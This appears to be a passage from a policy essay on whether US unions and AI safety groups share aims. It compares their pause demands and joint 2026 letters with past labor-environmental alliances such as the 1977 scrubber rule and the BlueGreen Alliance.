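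The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* says that workers mostly resist "unilateral deployment" rather than the technology, and that many like tools that save them repetitive work. Workers who would accept AI after proper consultation are unlikely to want companies to stop developing it. But unions and AI safety advocates both object to companies making major decisions without consulting anyone.

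Even when unions and safety groups ask for a pause, they may mean different things. Wilkins wrote in *Injury to One* that the union leaders who met Bernie Sanders in April were renewing his call for a pause on AI development until workers had a safety net. That overstates their agreement, since most of them asked for something else. A pause of this kind would end when Congress passed generous benefits, even if the next model could help someone make a pathogen. Safety groups would end their pause once the model was safe, even if millions of people were out of work. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reported a sense of inevitability in the speeches. Sanders thought millions of drivers would very likely lose their jobs within a decade unless there was a "counter reaction".

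The strongest evidence against shared aims comes from construction unions, which refused to accept the loss of jobs. But some people who worry about catastrophe also oppose stopping construction. A Common Dreams essay by a longtime organizer against war and racism, who fears human extinction from AI, urges unions to make democratic control of the technology a central demand but opposes an "indiscriminate halt" to data centers. An electrician and this organizer could therefore both oppose Sanders's bill, but that would not show that they shared aims.

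### Who fears being crowded out

Some safety advocates worry that an alliance would push their cause aside. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer he feared that a popular movement would try to address everybody's concerns and end up dropping existential risk. McCoy answered that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that the constituencies that take part will shape the law. In a 2025 poll, existential risk came last among the public's AI worries in every demographic group. That result supports both arguments, because a cause with so few voters needs allies, but those allies can easily drop it.

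Three joint texts from 2026 offer limited evidence about who is right. The labor-led letter from the Economic Policy Institute, which safety groups signed in April, did not mention frontier models. The June letter, which a progressive campaign group organized, mentioned biological weapons among many other things. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the Future of Life Institute convened, included a ban on superintelligence. Leicht's fear came true when labor organizations drafted the text but not when a safety group did, which suggests that safety advocates should worry less about who signs a joint text and more about who drafts it.

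Unions, by contrast, fear that talk of distant catastrophe distracts governments from people losing their jobs now. Newsom's decisions have given both unions and safety advocates reason to complain. In 2024 he signed the performers' replica bills and vetoed SB 1047, and in 2025 he signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 7. Nobody has shown that he traded one for the other, but each year he could point to the AI legislation he had signed. That would have been harder if each camp had protested the veto of the other's bill as loudly as the veto of its own.

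Critics also disagree over whether the movement should work with conservatives. Another Transformer reader warned that a purely left-wing movement would not move a right-wing administration, while the World Socialist Web Site condemns Weingarten for sharing a platform with Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. The declaration's supporters include conservatives. In the Future of Life Institute release, one of them, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project." Sabatier's framework allows for an alliance like this because coalition members need to share policy core beliefs but not deep core beliefs. But a union could hardly expect all these allies to help it pass SB 947.

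### What held labor and environmental groups together

American unions and environmental groups have been making and breaking alliances for about 50 years. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1977 required costly scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, at every new coal-fired power plant, even those burning low-sulfur coal. Yandle notes that eastern producers of high-sulfur coal and most environmental groups welcomed the rule. It also protected eastern miners' jobs by removing utilities' main reason to switch to cleaner western coal, and the miners' union supported it. The alliance worked because the regulation itself benefited the miners. But the rule cost more than it needed to and, in some places, may have done less for air quality than a cheaper rule would have.

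In the early 1990s, court decisions and federal rules protecting the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of public forest to logging, and lumber prices soared. The timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had restricted logging on only 320,000 acres to protect the bird, reported quarterly earnings of $86.6 million, up 81% from a year earlier. Loggers who depended on public land did not benefit from the higher prices. A data center moratorium could have a similar effect. Owners of existing data centers would face no new competitors and would charge more for scarce computing power, while the electricians who build data centers would be out of work.

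The longest-lasting partnership is the BlueGreen Alliance, which the United Steelworkers and the Sierra Club founded in 2006. Steelworkers are exposed to a mill's pollution before its neighbors are, and some make parts for wind turbines, so they gained from the policies the environmentalists wanted. The Laborers' union, which builds pipelines, joined later but quit in 2012 over the Keystone XL oil pipeline. The alliance survived because its other members still had a reason to stay and its program went beyond any single project.

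Unions and AI safety groups have no permanent body of this kind and have mostly cooperated on individual letters. Frontier safety also has no equivalent of the wind turbine, a product that union members would be paid to make. Outside testing might fill that role if it employed enough people. For example, a law could require unionized human testers to examine every new frontier model, even for dangers that automated tests detect better. Unions would probably defend that law for decades, but as with the scrubber rule, some of the money would pay for jobs instead of safety.
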